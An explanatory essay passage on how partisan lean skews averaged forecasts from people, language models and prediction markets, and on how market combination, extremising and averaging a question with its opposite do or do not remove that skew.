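A crowd of people can include both Democrats and Republicans. If each person overstates their own party's chances by five points, the average has no skew when the crowd is evenly split. With 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans, it leans two points toward the Democrats.

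Balancing a panel by party doesn't remove the skew if one side's forecasts respond more to politics. Among the Wall Street Journal's economists, an equal mix of the two parties would have forecast average growth of 2.62% under Democratic presidents and 2.90% under Republican ones. Most of the increase comes from the Republicans, and the Democrats' forecasts don't offset it. Some of the increase may have been justified, but balancing the panel wouldn't remove the part that wasn't.

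Models trained on similar text are less likely to have leans that offset each other. The direction of a model's lean can also change between elections, so two models that offset each other in one election may not do so in the next. Taking the median can leave more skew than taking the mean. If seven models lean five points toward the Democrats and three lean five points toward the Republicans, the mean leans two points toward the Democrats and the median leans five.

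Developers could prompt a model to forecast as a Democrat and as a Republican and then average the two forecasts, but this wouldn't remove the model's own lean. Suppose a model's ordinary forecast for the Democrat is five points too high, a Democratic persona adds three points, and a Republican persona subtracts three. The two personas' forecasts are eight and two points too high, so their average is still five points too high. Weighting forecasters according to their measured biases could do better, but measuring those biases takes many resolved questions.

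### Adding the market price

Combining the models' forecasts with a market price is promising because the price adds traders' information to the models'. Alur and colleagues tested this on questions about politics, economics and technology from a large prediction market. Their system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but a combination with about one third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can therefore improve the market's forecast when the two are combined.

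The margin is less certain than it would be with 1,610 independent questions, because the questions came from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, and all resolved within about seven weeks. Part of the gain might also come from correcting political market prices, which Le found are too close to 50%. That correction needs no new information, and Alur and colleagues had already pushed their system's forecasts away from 50%. Comparing the combination with a market price adjusted in the same way would show how much the system's own information added.

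The result doesn't hold everywhere. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, the score of Alur and colleagues' system worsened from 0.075 to 0.079 when combined with the market price. Tao and colleagues found that even a combination weighted toward the market did worse than the market alone, which scored 0.176. They had only 144 questions, so a small difference could easily be chance. But their models also had less to add, because the average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but only about half as good at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

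Combining a system's forecast with the market price brings in part of the market's lean, as showing a model the price does. If a system that leans five points toward the Democrats gets one third of the weight and the market gets the rest, the skew disappears only if the market leans 2.5 points toward the Republicans.

### Who sets the market price?

In the autumn of 2024, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a chance 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based models did. Critics blamed the traders, who were mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this criticism with trading records from Kalshi, where 86% of election traders were male and half were under 30. They compared average daily Brier scores for the national race:

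| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, Polymarket, Betfair and UK bookmakers | 0.166–0.185 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver's model) | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight and The Economist | 0.252 |

Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in all seven battleground states and in 19 Senate races combined. But these results depend heavily on the outcome of one election. A steady forecast of 59% for Trump scores 0.168 because he won, but it would have scored 0.348 if Kamala Harris had won. A poll-based forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. The comparison can't show whether the markets had better information or a Republican lean that happened to match the result. In 24 House districts, where Kalshi's markets were small and only six days old, FiveThirtyEight did better, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

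Crane and Strumpf cite stronger evidence on bias from a study by Zitzewitz, which found no sign that markets from 1880 to 2025 overpriced candidates of the left or the right.

The trading records also help explain how an unrepresentative group might produce a fair price. Kalshi's trading volume came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of it went to Republican positions. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their trades was unrelated to how their home area voted.

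However, home area is a weak measure of a trader's own politics. A young man who trades heavily from a Democratic city may well be a Republican, so finding no link with how his neighbours vote doesn't rule out a link with how he votes.

In PredictIt's 2016 records, registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, and Crane and Strumpf argue that this stopped profit-seeking traders from correcting the partisans' prices. The two markets differ in other ways, so the cap may not be the only reason.

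On this account, a market can be fair without a balance of Democrats and Republicans, because larger bets move the price more. Someone who thinks partisans have made a contract too expensive can bet heavily against them. A simple average of models doesn't allow for this, because it gives every model the same weight, even if one has better evidence.

The mechanism requires enough well-informed money, which many markets lack. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), an advocacy group's analysis of congressional betting up to August, reports that the top 1% of accounts made up 68% of Polymarket's volume and that 80% of its markets had fewer than 100 accounts. Concentration isn't harmful in itself, since Kalshi's heavy traders may have been the ones who corrected prices. But in a market with few traders, one person's lean can determine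 the price, and any forecast combined with that price will take on part of that lean.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

An average of forecasts is often too close to 50%, so many forecasting systems extremise it, which means moving it further from 50%. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each finds independent evidence that makes an event three times as likely as not. Each forecasts 75%, so their average is also 75%. The combined evidence supports odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Doubling the log-odds of the average gives 90%.

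If both forecasters had read the same article, 75% would already be right. The more information forecasters share, the less extremising is justified. Language models share much of their training text and are often given the same news, so a multiplier that suits a diverse human crowd may be too large for them. Models also tend to hedge, which is a separate reason to extremise.

Extremising an average enlarges its skew, just as Platt scaling does for a single forecast. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 turns 55% into about 57.5%, so in an even race a five-point skew becomes about 7.5 points. If a developer measures the five-point skew in the average, subtracting it before extremising gives 50%, while subtracting it afterwards leaves about 52.5%.

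The effect on accuracy varies too. Extremising improved Alur and colleagues' forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied a similar correction to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. Violations of the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100% grew by 27.8%. For example, if a model gives both an event and its opposite 60%, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 raises each to about 65% and the total from 120% to about 130%.

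### Averaging a question with its opposite

Asking about the opposite event fixes a different problem. A system can ask for the chance that the Democrat wins and, separately, the chance that the Republican wins, then calculate

combined forecast = ½ × [P(Democrat wins) + 100 − P(Republican wins)]

If p is the Democrat's true chance, a is the overclaiming and s is the skew toward the Democrats, this comes to p + s, because averaging cancels the overclaiming but not the skew.

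For example, the model that answered 73% and 43% in an even race both overclaimed and favoured the Democrats. Its combined forecast would be ½ × (73 + 57) = 65%, which is eight points closer to 50% than its original 73% but still has the full 15-point skew.

Removing overclaiming is worthwhile. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the probabilities given for a question and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Adjusting each group of related forecasts as little as possible to make them consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. For a simple pair, this adjustment is the formula above. Averaging ten runs of the original question helped more than consistency alone, improving the score by 6.6%.

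The best results came from a small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together, which improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. Reading the reasoning could expose a partisan argument, such as a forecast that relies on only one side's polls. But the training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts, and leaving a consistent lean in place fully satisfies the last two.

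Averaging a model's forecasts before and after swapping the party labels would cancel a skew caused by the labels, but only in an invented race. For a real candidate, changing the party changes the question, because the party affects who will vote for them. Hiding the label doesn't work either, because a model can usually infer the party from the candidate's name, and if it couldn't, it would lack information it needs for the forecast.
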